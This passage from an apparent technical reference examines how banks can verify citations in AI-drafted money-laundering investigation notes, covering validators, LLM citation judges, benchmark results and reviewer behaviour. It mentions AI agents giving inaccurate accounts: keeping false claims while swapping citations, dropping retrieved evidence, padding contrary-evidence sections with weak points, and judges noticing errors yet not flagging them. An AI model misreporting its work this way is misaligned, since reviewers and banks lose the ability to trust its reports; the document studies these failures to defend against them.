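
### An example that recomputes its findings

OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), published in July, gives developers working code for several of these checks. The example is an invented company, Northstar Imports, which sells home goods wholesale. Its file contains four transactions, all on 4 May 2026:

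| Identifier | Time (UTC) | Transaction | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TXN-001 | 09:20 | Cash deposit | $9,200 |
| TXN-002 | 11:05 | Cash deposit | $9,500 |
| TXN-003 | 13:40 | Cash deposit | $9,800 |
| TXN-004 | 16:10 | Wire to a supplier in the UK | $28,200 |

The agent has three tools, which return the customer's profile, return the transactions, and run fixed rules that look for two patterns. The first pattern is at least three cash deposits on one day, each from $9,000 to just under $10,000. The second is a later wire on the same day for at least 90% of that cash. Northstar fits both, with three deposits totalling $28,500 and a wire for 98.9% of that amount.

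The agent must return each finding in a fixed form as well as in prose, with separate fields for the pattern, the transaction identifiers, the number of deposits, their total, the wire and the percentage. A validator then runs the rules again and compares every field with the results. It also checks that the agent used all three tools, that the case number is right, and that the agent has neither given itself permission to draft a report nor decided whether the bank should file one.

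In one of the notebook's tests, the code changes the cash total from $28,500 to $50,000 and leaves the citations alone. All three cited deposits exist, so a program that only looked up identifiers would accept the finding. The validator rejects it because the total does not match. A second test cites a transaction that doesn't exist, TXN-999, and the validator rejects that too.

These tests show that the validator works, but they don't show how often a model makes such mistakes, because in the default run ordinary code fills in the findings instead of a model. The validator also uses the same rules as the agent's tool. If those rules didn't account for a reversed deposit, the tool would give the agent a wrong total and the validator would confirm it. A bank should write its validator separately from the tool, or at least test the shared rules against totals calculated by hand.

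The code also assumes that both patterns are present. The form requires exactly two findings, and the validator accepts only findings that the rules produce, so a customer with nothing suspicious on the account would cause an error. A bank adapting the example would have to change this first, because banks close many alerts without finding anything.

### The unchecked narrative

The validator does not check the free text in the findings. The agent's instructions prohibit adding other amounts there, but no code enforces this, so a summary could include $50,000 next to a field that correctly contains $28,500.

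The gap is wider in the next step. Once a person approves the findings, a second agent drafts the narrative for a suspicious activity report. The software checks four things about the draft:

- The agent's calls to its three tools all returned a result.
- The case number is right.
- The draft cites at least one transaction, and every cited transaction exists.
- The disclaimer contains the words "qualified human review".

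The draft could say, "On 4 May the company deposited $50,000 in cash at three branches," and cite TXN-001, TXN-002 and TXN-003. That sentence would pass all four checks, although the total is false and the file contains nothing about branches. The validator rejected the $50,000 figure in the findings, but the same figure would reach the reviewer in the narrative.

The draft includes a list of claims with their citations, but the software never compares the list with the narrative. A sentence can be missing from the list, and the whole draft needs only one valid citation to pass. OpenAI acknowledges this limit and tells developers that a qualified reviewer must still confirm each claim in the narrative. The drafting agent is given the approved findings, which should make wrong totals less likely.

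A bank could close much of the gap by using values that the validator has already confirmed. Software could insert these values into the narrative through placeholders, or compare every number in the text with them, as in Proof-Carrying Numbers. The software should also require every factual sentence to appear in the list of claims. "At three branches" would then be a claim with no supporting field, and the software could block it without using a model.

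### Sending failed claims back to the agent

In the alert-sorting design by Torres and colleagues, a verifier checks that each cited item was in the evidence supplied, then compares amounts, dates, the order of events and thresholds with the stored records. If a check fails, the agent gets a specific message, for example that its total conflicts with a particular item, and writes a corrected version.

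The agent may respond by changing the citation and keeping the false claim, which is a form of post-rationalization. The software should therefore repeat all the checks after each correction and keep the rejected versions. It should also limit the number of attempts.

Torres and colleagues add a test of whether the model depends on the evidence it cites: they remove an important item and run the same alert again. The model should stop citing the missing item and adjust its explanation or recommendation. For Alder, the software could remove the onboarding form. If the new note still gives £20,000 as the expected cash, the agent must have another source for it, perhaps last year's case note.

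They compared three versions of their system. The first had no retrieval, so the model received only a summary of the alert and some transactions. The second retrieved evidence from customer files, bank policies and past cases. The third added the removal test and similar "counterfactual" checks, which change a fact to test whether the recommendation changes.

| Measure | Without retrieval | With retrieval | With counterfactual checks added |
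| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citation validity | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Numerical inconsistency | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Correct response when evidence is removed | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

"Evidence support" has a weaker meaning here than in the rest of this reference. It is the share of sentences whose cited evidence contains the names and figures they mention. "The customer expected £20,000 of cash a month" would count as supported by the overdraft line if that line included the customer's name. The sentence about Daniel Okafor's disqualification would count too. The true rate of support could therefore be well below 0.88.

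The table also can't show how much the correction loop helped, because all three versions used it. Their shared use of the loop makes the validity scores puzzling, since a verifier that rejects invented identifiers should leave none. The version without retrieval had no evidence bundle to cite from, which may explain its validity score of 0.62. A bank should block any note with an invalid identifier, which brings the error rate for that check to zero.

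The alerts and transactions were mostly synthetic, and software generated the summaries of past cases. Torres and colleagues warn that the gains may not carry over to a real bank. They suggest running the system alongside staff on historical alerts before anyone relies on it.

### How a support judge reads a claim

Claims that no fixed rule can test go to a support judge, which checks whether the cited evidence supports the claim. The simplest kind is an ordinary language model with a short prompt. One prompt in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) gives the model a question, a claim and the cited evidence. The model must return a number from 0.00, if the evidence is unrelated or contradicts the claim, to 1.00, if it supports every part of the claim. The software then accepts claims that score above a chosen threshold.

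Other scorers are smaller and cheaper to run. Some count the words the claim and the evidence share. Others convert both texts to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measure how similar the lists are. Entailment models, the closest to a real judge, are trained on examples to predict whether one text follows from another.

Ding and colleagues tested eight of these cheaper scorers on sets of AI-written answers that people had already labelled. They measured the chance that a scorer ranks a supported claim above an unsupported one, so a result of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

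| Scorer | Short claims (AttributedQA) | Long answers (LFQA) | Search answers (Stanford-GenSearch) | Expert questions (ExpertQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore, which compares word meanings | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| MiniCheck, built to check claims against sources | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on short claims and almost useless on LFQA. Evidence length may be part of the reason, since the evidence averaged 103 words in the short-claim set and 321 in LFQA. On another set, with long answers but short evidence, the model was again the best, at 0.80. Ding and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause.

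A bank can't solve this by choosing the scorer with the best average. When the researchers picked the scorer with the best average on three of the sets and used it on the fourth, it scored 0.17 lower on average than the best scorer for that set. With MiniCheck on every set, the gap was only 0.04. Alder's file contains both a short register entry and a long onboarding document, so a bank should test its scorer on each kind of evidence separately.

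Claude Opus 4.8, with the prompt above, was steadier, scoring between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four sets, but it cost about 100 times as much as the cheaper scorers. It also returned no usable score for 72 of 480 claims (15%). Unless the bank's software treats a missing score as a failed check, those claims will reach the reviewer looking as if they had passed. The researchers also gave the model only the first 1,500 characters of the evidence, which in a bank file could cut off the line that contradicts the claim.

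### What judges accept by mistake

Models that judge citations are better at catching claims that the evidence contradicts than claims it doesn't address. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested seven models on 3,396 claims about New York court decisions, supplying the full decision each time. The models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those that it never mentioned. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted less than 4% of each kind.

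One cause is that models fill gaps with what they learned in training. In one case, the claim said an appeal concerned a driver who left the scene of an accident, but the decision gave only the number of the traffic law, not what it covers. Most of the models accepted the claim because they had learned about the law in training. Similarly, a model could have learned that the "FZE" in Meridian Supply FZE usually means a company in a free-trade zone, and accept a claim about the zone that isn't in the cited payment record. The claim may well be true, but the agent should cite a company register for it.

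A judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of error. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), judges scored 0.83 to 0.93 at telling faulty records from sound ones when the errors were wrong patient identifiers, doses, units or codes, but 0.45 to 0.74 when the errors were missing steps or misused evidence. A bank's fixed rules already catch most wrong identifiers and amounts, so a judge would be most useful for the kinds of error it detects less reliably. Omissions are harder still. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that judges noticed them little more often than chance.

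The clinical study also suggests that some judges detect an error and still don't flag the record. As with the sanctions alerts, ordinary code can catch this by comparing the judge's reasons with its verdict, provided the judge must list any details missing from the evidence.

### What judges reject by mistake

Judges also reject claims that are properly supported. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, planted errors in a long report on 25 topics and asked eight models whether each source supported its claim. The models rejected about 86% of the subtlest errors, such as understated numbers, and nearly all of the most obvious ones. But they rejected between 18% and 47% of the good citations, a rough range because only about 115 of the 624 citations were good. Price did not predict accuracy, even though the most expensive model cost 49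 times as much as the cheapest.

A stricter prompt can increase false alarms. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on citations in legal documents, some of which the researchers had changed. GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of the errors in one set and 82.0% in the other, and wrongly flagged 13.1% and 14.4% of the good citations. Instructions to check the cited page more closely made models more likely to flag any citation, so they caught more errors, but their false alarm rates also rose by 1 to 25 percentage points.

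Worked examples seem more promising. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), adding a few to the prompt improved 11 of 12 models. A bank could use examples from its own notes, including a claim that is probably true but has no support in the cited item.

The bank also needs reliable labels to test its judge. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors, who sometimes read the passages carelessly. They gave the same verdict as GPT-4o in 56% of cases, and most disagreements were about partial support. Another person who reviewed some of the disagreements agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first assessor. Splitting a note into single claims should reduce partial support, but a second investigator should still check the labels.

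### The errors left in a 40-claim note

Suppose a note has 40 claims and 2% of them are wrong. The judge catches 85% of the wrong claims and mistakenly flags 5% of the right ones.

- The note has 0.8 wrong claims on average (40 × 0.02).
- The judge catches 0.68 of them (0.8 × 0.85) and misses 0.12.
- It also flags 1.96 of the 39.2 right claims (39.2 × 0.05).
- The reviewer therefore sees 2.64 flags, of which 0.68 are right, or about 26%.

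Across 1,000 such notes, the judge would catch 680 errors, miss 120 and raise 1,960 false alarms. If errors are independent, 55% of notes would contain at least one error before the check, and about 11% would contain at least one that the judge missed. About 93% of notes would have at least one flag, so a rule requiring a second review of every flagged note would apply to nearly all of them.

The next table applies the same calculation to rates from the tests above. Some rates come from combining or rearranging the published scores, and none of the tests used bank investigation notes.

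| Judge and test | Errors caught | Right claims flagged | Missed errors per note | False alarms per note | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed rates | 85% | 5% | 0.12 | 2.0 | 26% |
| Seven-model average, Demir and Canbaz | 92% | 2% | 0.06 | 0.9 | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 on the easier legal set, *Is this Citation on Point?* | 82% | 14% | 0.14 | 5.6 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 on the harder legal set, *Is this Citation on Point?* | 60% | 13% | 0.32 | 5.1 | 9% |
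| GPT-5.4-mini, Leung and colleagues | 86% | 18% | 0.11 | 7.2 | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Leung and colleagues | 98% | 47% | 0.02 | 18.4 | 4% |

Most of these results show a false-alarm rate above the assumed 5%. The last judge misses almost nothing, but it would flag nearly half of every note. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with references. When 2% of the references were bad, the best independent checkers found one real error for every six to ten flags.

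The share of flags that are correct also depends on how accurate the agent is. If 10% of claims were wrong, about 65% of the flags would be correct. If only 0.5% were wrong, the share would drop to 8% with the same judge. A bank that switches to a more accurate agent should therefore expect a larger share of its judge's flags to be false alarms.

If the definite checks run first and settle 28 of the 40 claims without mistakes, leaving 12 for the judge, false alarms fall from about 2 per note to 0.6, and 57% of all flags are right. This is a favourable case, because a recomputed total can still use the wrong definition, and the 12 remaining claims probably contain more than their share of errors.

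### Adding a second judge

If two judges each missed 15% of errors and their mistakes were independent, only about 2% of errors would get past both. In practice, judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different developers. At that correlation, 7.6% of errors would get past both judges. The models in that test were choosing the better of two answers, so the correlation could be different for checking citations.

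The bank also has to decide what to do when the judges disagree. If one flag is enough, the 40-claim note has on average 0.06 missed errors and about 3 false alarms. If both judges must flag a claim, it has 0.18 missed errors and 0.9 false alarms. Requiring only one flag suits claims that could change the decision, such as the link between Alder's director and the disqualified man, while requiring both suits minor details.

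Pairing a leading model with an open one may help more than pairing two leading models. The mixed pair's errors had a correlation of only 0.07, which would let about 3% of errors past both judges. But the open models were less accurate on that test, so a bank would have to test the pair on its own notes before relying on it.

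## Errors that pass every citation check

Even if the software and both judges correctly accept every claim in the Alder note, the bank could still make the wrong decision. The note may leave out a record that changes the picture, rely on a search that missed something, cite a genuine record with false contents, or draw the wrong conclusion from true facts.

### Records the note leaves out

This example adds two invented records to the Alder case. On 24 February, Daniel Okafor emailed the bank that Alder was closing a showroom and would sell off the stock for cash in March. On 7 April, two days before the agent's investigation, Meridian paid £45,000 into Okafor's personal account at the same bank. The email offers an innocent explanation for the cash, while the payment suggests that some of the money went abroad and came back to the director. The note mentions neither record, but every sentence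 in it is still supported.

The agent may have read the email and dismissed it as irrelevant. It probably never saw the payment, which went to another account after the period it was examining.

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 24 real cryptocurrency incidents. An agent starts with a few known transfers, queries the surrounding records and lists the transfers it considers part of the case. The researchers compare this list with labels from two earlier studies. In the median case, 95% of the transfers that GPT-6 Astra submitted belonged to the case, but it submitted only 66% of all the transfers that did. A citation check resembles the first measurement because it tests only what the agent included.

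The three largest cases each had more than 48,000 relevant transfers. The agent retrieved fewer than 2.5% of them and submitted fewer than 2%. In one of these cases, it ended the investigation after 34 of the 50 rounds it was allowed.

In the other 21 cases, the agent had usually found the missing records but didn't submit them. The published results imply that it left out about 4,650 relevant transfers in these cases, and that nearly nine in ten of those had appeared in its query results. In the worst case, it retrieved all 189 relevant transfers but submitted only six transfers, one of which was relevant.

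Some of these omissions were reasonable. In one case, the agent left out 193 relevant transfers it had seen, but 192 of them had an amount of zero. In another, it excluded payments because stolen money had mixed with other funds and it could not confirm the connection. The 66% therefore probably understates how much of the useful evidence the agent found. Blockchain tracing also differs from bank work, and Alder's account is tiny by comparison. But an agent that drops records it has retrieved could also drop Okafor's email.

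A bank could not tell from precision alone that a model had left out relevant transfers it had retrieved. On the 2025 Bybit theft, four models had precision between 87% and 95%, but GPT-6 Astra kept 52% of the relevant transfers it had retrieved, while the three GPT-5.6 models each kept less than 5%.

### Making omissions visible

The most direct remedy is a list of evidence that the agent must examine for each type of alert. For a cash alert on a company account, it could include these items:

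| Required evidence | What it adds to the Alder case |
| --- | --- |
| Messages from the customer in the 90 days before the alert | The email about the clearance sale |
| Directors' and owners' accounts at the bank, up to the day of the investigation | The £45,000 from Meridian |
| Earlier alerts and their outcomes | The alert that the bank closed in November 2025 |
| The same month in the previous year | Whether Alder often receives more cash in March |

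Software can check the agent's log to confirm that the agent ran every query on a required list. It can also require the note to cite each result or give a reason for leaving it out. The list covers only what somebody thought of in advance, so the bank should extend it whenever a later review finds an omission.

In a section for contrary evidence, the agent has to name the records that count most against its recommendation, including records that no list anticipates. For the Alder alert, it would name the email if it recommends escalating and the payment if it recommends closing. The agent could fill this section with weak points that are easy to dismiss, so a second agent that has not seen the note could instead search the file for the best case for the opposite decision.

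The note should also account for the records the agent retrieved but did not cite. For Alder, this could read: "The agent retrieved 71 items and cited 23. The other 48 are 41 unrelated card payments, 6 duplicates and 1 customer email." Most reviewers would open the email. They would learn little from the total of 48 without the breakdown.

Fu and colleagues similarly recommend recording why an agent excluded a transfer, which would help to separate deliberate exclusions from oversights. They also suggest recording unfinished queries and unexplored branches. A bank needs this second record because a count of retrieved records can't include any that the agent never retrieved. A reviewer who sees an entry such as "Meridian's payments to other customers of the bank: not examined" can ask for that search.

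### Searches that find nothing

Sentence (e), "No adverse media was found on Meridian", is a null-result claim. No article can show that other articles don't exist, so the agent has to cite the search itself. A useful log would contain at least the following, again with invented values:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Names | Meridian Supply FZE, Meridian Supply, the Arabic name on its trade licence, its manager's name |
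| Added terms | Fraud, money laundering, sanctions and court, in English and Arabic |
| Sources | One web search service and one news archive |
| Time | 9 April 2026, 11:05 to 11:19 UTC |
| Results | 64 returned, 52 rejected by title, 12 opened |
| Opened and rejected | 9 about other companies called Meridian, with the detail that differs in each. 2 trade listings with nothing adverse |
| Opened but unreadable | 1 article behind a paywall |

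The nine rejected articles need the closest look. An agent can attach an unrelated company's record to Meridian, but it can also discard a relevant record because it wrongly concludes that the record is about an unrelated company. For instance, one of the nine might concern Meridian's parent company.

The number of results matters because search tools return them in pages. Fu and colleagues warn their agent in its instructions that "one returned page is not the whole range". If the agent had read only the first ten of the 64 results, sentence (e) would look the same.

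A search can also come back empty because the tool is broken. The software can test for this by running the same search on a company with well-known adverse coverage. If that search also returns nothing, the empty result for Meridian is not evidence that the company has no adverse coverage.

Even a working search can give different answers on different runs. Taktile (2026) found that its adverse-media agent produced different findings on the same business across identical runs. The agent was 83% consistent, which Taktile compares to the level of disagreement between senior compliance analysts.

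An empty search is stronger evidence that a company has no adverse coverage when the search rarely misses such coverage. Suppose 10% of companies like Meridian have adverse coverage, and the search finds it 80% of the time. Among 1,000 companies, 100 have coverage and the search misses 20 of them, while the other 900 correctly come back clean. The chance that a company with an empty search has adverse coverage is therefore 20 in 920, or about 2%. If the search finds coverage only half the time, the chance is about 5%.

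A second search lowers the risk further if it can find things the first one couldn't. Searching the same names on the same service again helps less, because both searches will miss a local newspaper the service doesn't index, or an article that names Meridian's parent instead of Meridian. Neither search can find an article published the next day.

The agent should therefore describe the search in the note: "On 9 April 2026, the agent searched two sources for Meridian, its Arabic name and its manager, and found no adverse reports about Meridian or its manager. There was one article the agent could not read." A reviewer who thinks this search was too limited can ask for more.

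### Genuine records with false contents

Alder filled in its own onboarding form, so the form proves only that Alder told the bank to expect £20,000 of cash a month. It doesn't prove sentence (d), that the customer expected that amount. A company planning to launder money would have good reason to give a false figure. It could also supply an invoice from Meridian for £99,000 of desks that never existed, and the agent could cite every line of it correctly.

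Official registers have the same weakness when they publish what companies tell them. In 2013 Kevin Brewer registered John Vincent Cable Services Ltd and listed Vince Cable, then the UK's business secretary, as a director. According to Kingsley Napley's *Falling Foul of False Filings* (2018), Companies House believed that Brewer was the first company director prosecuted for filing false information under the Companies Act 2006. Until someone corrected the entry, an agent could have made a false claim about who ran the company and supported it with an accurate citation.

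In early 2024, false filings made it look as if 190 companies had repaid secured loans. R3's *False filings to Companies House ‘put appointments and charges at risk’* (2024) reports that there were 800 filings, probably from one person at an address in Northern Ireland. The motive is less clear. Tax Policy Associates' *The weird Companies House bank fraud* (2024) originally treated the case as a possible fraud, but an update describes the filer as a "sovereign citizen", a term for people who reject the authority of the state's laws.

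DLA Piper (2024) reports that the registrar removed the false forms overnight between 5 and 6 March, using powers that had just come into force. Before that, each correction would have required a court order. Companies House informed some affected bodies but, according to R3, made no public announcement. Suppose an agent had checked one of these companies on 1 March and written that its loan was repaid. A reviewer who opened the register a week later would have found the loan outstanding again and could easily have blamed the agent. The stored copy would show that the agent had reported the register correctly.

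Other false filings concern a company's size. Tax Policy Associates (2025) built a tool that took three minutes to find sixteen fake "banks" with invented assets. A British company needs permission to put "bank" in its name, but it could classify itself as a bank on the register without permission. An agent might treat the classification and the balance sheet as two pieces of evidence that the company is substantial, although the same person could have invented both.

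Someone other than the company may also be able to change its entry. *Companies House flaw exposed five million directors and enabled company hijacking* (Neidle, 2026) reported a flaw that for five months let users change other companies' details and even file accounts. Such changes normally require a company's authentication code, according to *Companies House issues security statement regarding WebFiling security issue* (Marjoribanks, 2026). Companies House closed the filing service on 13 March 2026, the day it learned of the flaw, and reopened it three days later. Alder's deposits fall in the same month, so a reviewer might ask whether any of its register details changed during those five months.

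### What identity verification changed

Since 18 November 2025, new directors of British companies have had to verify their identity before their appointment. Existing directors had to do so by their company's next annual confirmation statement, so in April 2026 Okafor may not have reached his deadline.

Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 12 million verified appointments after one year. Verification also led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people who control companies. Such corrections should make identity links more reliable. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reports that 88.1% of companies had met the requirements by 11 November.

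False entries may be more common among the companies that have not complied. *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, from the data company Shareflo, identifies 33,675 companies with overdue annual statements and at least one director who shows no sign of having verified their identity. Shareflo suggests that many of these directors cannot prove who they are. Some may just be late or have abandoned the business. Companies House plans to mark missed deadlines on the public register, and an agent should copy any mark into the evidence item.

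Identity verification makes it much harder to appoint a government minister as a director without his knowledge. It does not test a company's accounts, and a verified director may still be acting for someone else. The people behind the sixteen fake banks could have verified their identities and filed the same balance sheets.

The best remedy is to record who supplied the information in each evidence item and whether anyone checked it. The wording of the note can then follow from the source:

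| Evidence | Supplied by | Wording that the evidence supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Onboarding form | Alder | "Alder told the bank to expect £20,000 of cash a month." |
| Invoice for desks | Alder | "Alder supplied an invoice from Meridian for £99,000." |
| Accounts on the company register | Alder | "Alder reported sales of £1.1 million." |
| Cash deposits | The bank's own systems | "The account received 13 cash deposits, not counting one that the bank reversed." |

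If a claim could change the decision, the agent should also look for a source that the customer doesn't control, such as a shipping company's record of delivering the desks. A commercial database that copies the company register doesn't count as a second source for a register entry.

### Right facts, wrong decision

Now suppose the agent finds both the email and the £45,000 payment, cites them correctly and recommends closing the alert because the clearance sale explains the cash. The facts are right, but the reasoning is poor. The sale doesn't explain why most of the money went to Meridian within two days, or why Meridian then paid the director.

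L1 AML Bench, a benchmark published in December, suggests that this kind of mistake is common. In *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, Randall (2026) reports that Bretton AI tested 14 models on 79 first-line investigations of money-laundering alerts. To pass a case, a model had to be right about whether to escalate it and also write a record that was accurate and would stand up to scrutiny. Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 43% of cases. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 40%, Claude Opus 5.5 37%, GPT-6 Astra 34% and GPT-6.1 Sol 33%.

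In 65% of attempts, the model reached the same decision as the human analysts. Only 28% of attempts both matched the analysts' decision and met the required standard for reasoning and documentation, so more than half of the matching decisions had inadequate reasoning or documentation. In cases with ten or more counterparties, the average pass rate was 13%. In 24 of the 79 cases, no model passed.

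For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of wrong decisions came from errors of judgement rather than errors in the data. If a model is wrong in 35% of cases and 70% of those errors are errors of judgement, correcting all its data would still leave it wrong in about 25% of cases, and better citations would do little to reduce that figure.

A bank can't assume that an agent with poor judgement will err on the side of caution. Eight of the models missed necessary escalations more often than they wrongly escalated harmless activity. In KYBench, by contrast, most false positives were real reports that were too old, too minor or unproven.

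Bretton has a commercial interest in these results. Its *AI-native financial crime operations* advertises investigations by AI agents and experienced investigators, and low scores for general models working alone make that service look more attractive. Some of the human decisions used for comparison could also be wrong or disputed, which may partly explain why every model failed 24 cases.

A separate test on a related task gave a similar result. O'Donoghue (2026) reports in *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong* that Cove Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, tested models from four leading developers on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts. The best models got one in three risk ratings wrong.

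### Where the facts end and the inference begins

Despite these results, citations can still help with judgement because they show a reviewer which parts of a note are facts and which are inference. If the software has verified everything in the Alder note except sentence (f), which says that the activity does not fit the stated business, the reviewer can spend most of their time on that sentence. The benchmark results suggest that this would be a good use of the time. OpenAI's money-laundering example divides the work in this way, with a model proposing an assessment, code verifying the claims and a person deciding.

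The reply is partly right, but it depends on the note making the boundary visible. "The cash came from a clearance sale" sounds like a fact, and the agent could link it to Okafor's email, but the email shows only that he announced a sale. Choosing which deposits to count is also a judgement, even though software can reproduce each total exactly. Even when the boundary is clear, a reviewer can't see a payment that the agent left out.

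The bank can make the boundary clearer by requiring a fixed form for every judgement. For Alder, it could be:

- Facts: Alder deposited £108,800 in cash and wired £99,000 to Meridian within two days. It had told the bank that it would hold a clearance sale. Meridian paid £45,000 to Alder's director on 7 April.
- Inference: A sale could explain the cash, but it does not explain the payment to the director. The alert should be escalated.
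- What would change this: A loan agreement or another record that explains the £45,000, and evidence that Meridian delivered goods to Alder.

A reviewer can now disagree with the inference without checking the facts again, and the last line gives an investigator something specific to look for. The bank could also give a second model the facts without the inference, and send the case to a senior investigator if the two models reach different decisions. Agreement between the models would be weaker evidence, since all 14 models in Bretton's test failed the same 24 cases.

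## How reviewers use the links, and when they stop looking

After the software has finished its checks, a reviewer has to approve the Alder note, correct it or send it back. For sentence (d), "At onboarding the customer expected £20,000 of cash a month", the work has four steps:

1. Open the link, which leads to the stored copy of the onboarding form.
2. Find the line "Cash: £20,000" and the heading above it.
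3. Compare the amount, the period and the source of the information with the sentence.
4. Accept or correct the sentence. The figure is right, but the form only shows what Alder said, so the reviewer changes the wording to "Alder told the bank to expect".

A correction can affect other claims. If the reviewer removes the reversed £9,600 deposit from the cash total, the share wired to Meridian rises above 90% and the escalation rule applies. The software should therefore reopen every claim that depends on a corrected one.

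### Forty links at 20 seconds each

Suppose a longer note has 40 claims and each link takes 20 seconds to check. Checking every link would take about 13 minutes, so a reviewer who decides 20 such cases a day would spend almost four and a half hours checking links.

Twenty seconds per claim is also optimistic. Slobodkin and colleagues measured 22 seconds for summaries with short cited passages, but a reviewer needs longer to judge an identity link or the definition of a total. If six of the 40 claims take two minutes each and the rest take 20 seconds, the note takes about 23 minutes to review.

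Without direct links, checking is much slower. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checking data-driven articles reached about six verdicts each in 24 minutes, although that time included reading the article and choosing what to check. In an eight-person study in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), participants who searched by keyword typically ran two searches and skimmed 18 matches to find a passage.

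A reviewer with five minutes for links can open 15 of the 40. If one claim is wrong and they choose links at random, they have a 37.5% chance of opening the link for that claim, and they still have to notice the error. Most links will confirm the note, so the reviewer will soon think it reasonable to open fewer.

### How often people open citations

None of the experiments in this section used bank investigators, so their numbers are only a rough guide to what a bank would see.

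The lowest figure comes from web search, where people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI-written summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) report this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, based on the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. The researchers collected the summaries in April and counted at most three sources for each, so they may have missed some clicks. People searching the web also have less reason to check sources than a reviewer who has to sign off a case.

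In a March 2024 experiment, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 online participants put their own questions to a chatbot (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. Moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check, so participants probably read a source for fewer answers than that.

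### Trust in links that nobody has opened

Participants in the same experiment rated answers with citations as more trustworthy than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one. Even random citations, taken from other people's questions, raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. When participants checked the random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 out of 10 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. This doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust, because people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it.

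Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. References raised trust in AI-written search answers, and invented or broken references raised it just as much as valid ones. The two studies reached different conclusions about whether people value relevant citations more, but bad citations raised trust in both. The 40 links in a bank's note will therefore probably reassure a reviewer before they open any.

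More detailed links can make people trust an AI less without making them edit its text more. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited AI-written scientific text using two interfaces, one with ordinary citations and one that linked individual claims to evidence and showed unsupported claims and omissions. With the second interface, trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but participants left just as much of the AI's text unchanged. More than half mentioned the time limit of around 20 minutes per task, and some found the interface slow or cluttered. A bank that adds claim-level links without giving reviewers time to use them could get the same result.

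Professional training doesn't solve the problem either. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained planted errors. According to epocrates, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of them didn't adequately address the errors. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. A doctor approving a fluent draft under time pressure is in much the same position as a bank reviewer, although the experiment wasn't about citations.

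### Highlighted passages, speed and missed errors

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three ways of showing evidence. They asked 162 members of the public to judge AI-generated answers about science articles. Of these answers, 30% were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages chosen by a search program, and the last had an explanation written by an AI model. The last two columns below are estimates calculated from the published averages.

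| Evidence shown | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements correct | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people missed many errors when they saw the AI explanation. Overall accuracy obscures this because they accepted nearly every answer and most answers were right. If 2% of the claims in a bank's notes were wrong, a reviewer who accepted every claim without looking would be 98% accurate.

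People checked claims faster with passages than with the full article and, in this test, did not miss more errors. But some of the planted errors were easy to spot, such as one that placed a study in Alberta instead of Scotland. It would be harder to spot an overdraft limit cited as expected cash if the amount was the same in both places.

*HoT* (2025) found a clearer drawback. Its method has a model highlight the key facts in a question and the matching facts in its own answer. In a test with 63 students, half of the answers were wrong. Students took 47 seconds per answer with highlights and 62 without. With highlights, they accepted more of the right answers (84% instead of 79%) but caught fewer of the wrong ones (55% instead of 72%).

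If those rates held when 2% of answers were wrong, highlights would raise overall accuracy from about 79% to 84%, but they would also raise the share of errors that readers miss from 28% to 45%. *HoT* can therefore be right that highlights should improve accuracy on real data, and a bank could still be worse off. SymGen's linked figures also made readers faster without helping them find more errors.

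The difference between the two experiments may come from how the text was chosen. A search program chose the passages in the test by Irons and colleagues, while in *HoT* the model highlighted the facts behind its own answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. The tasks were also very different, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### What to show beside the claim

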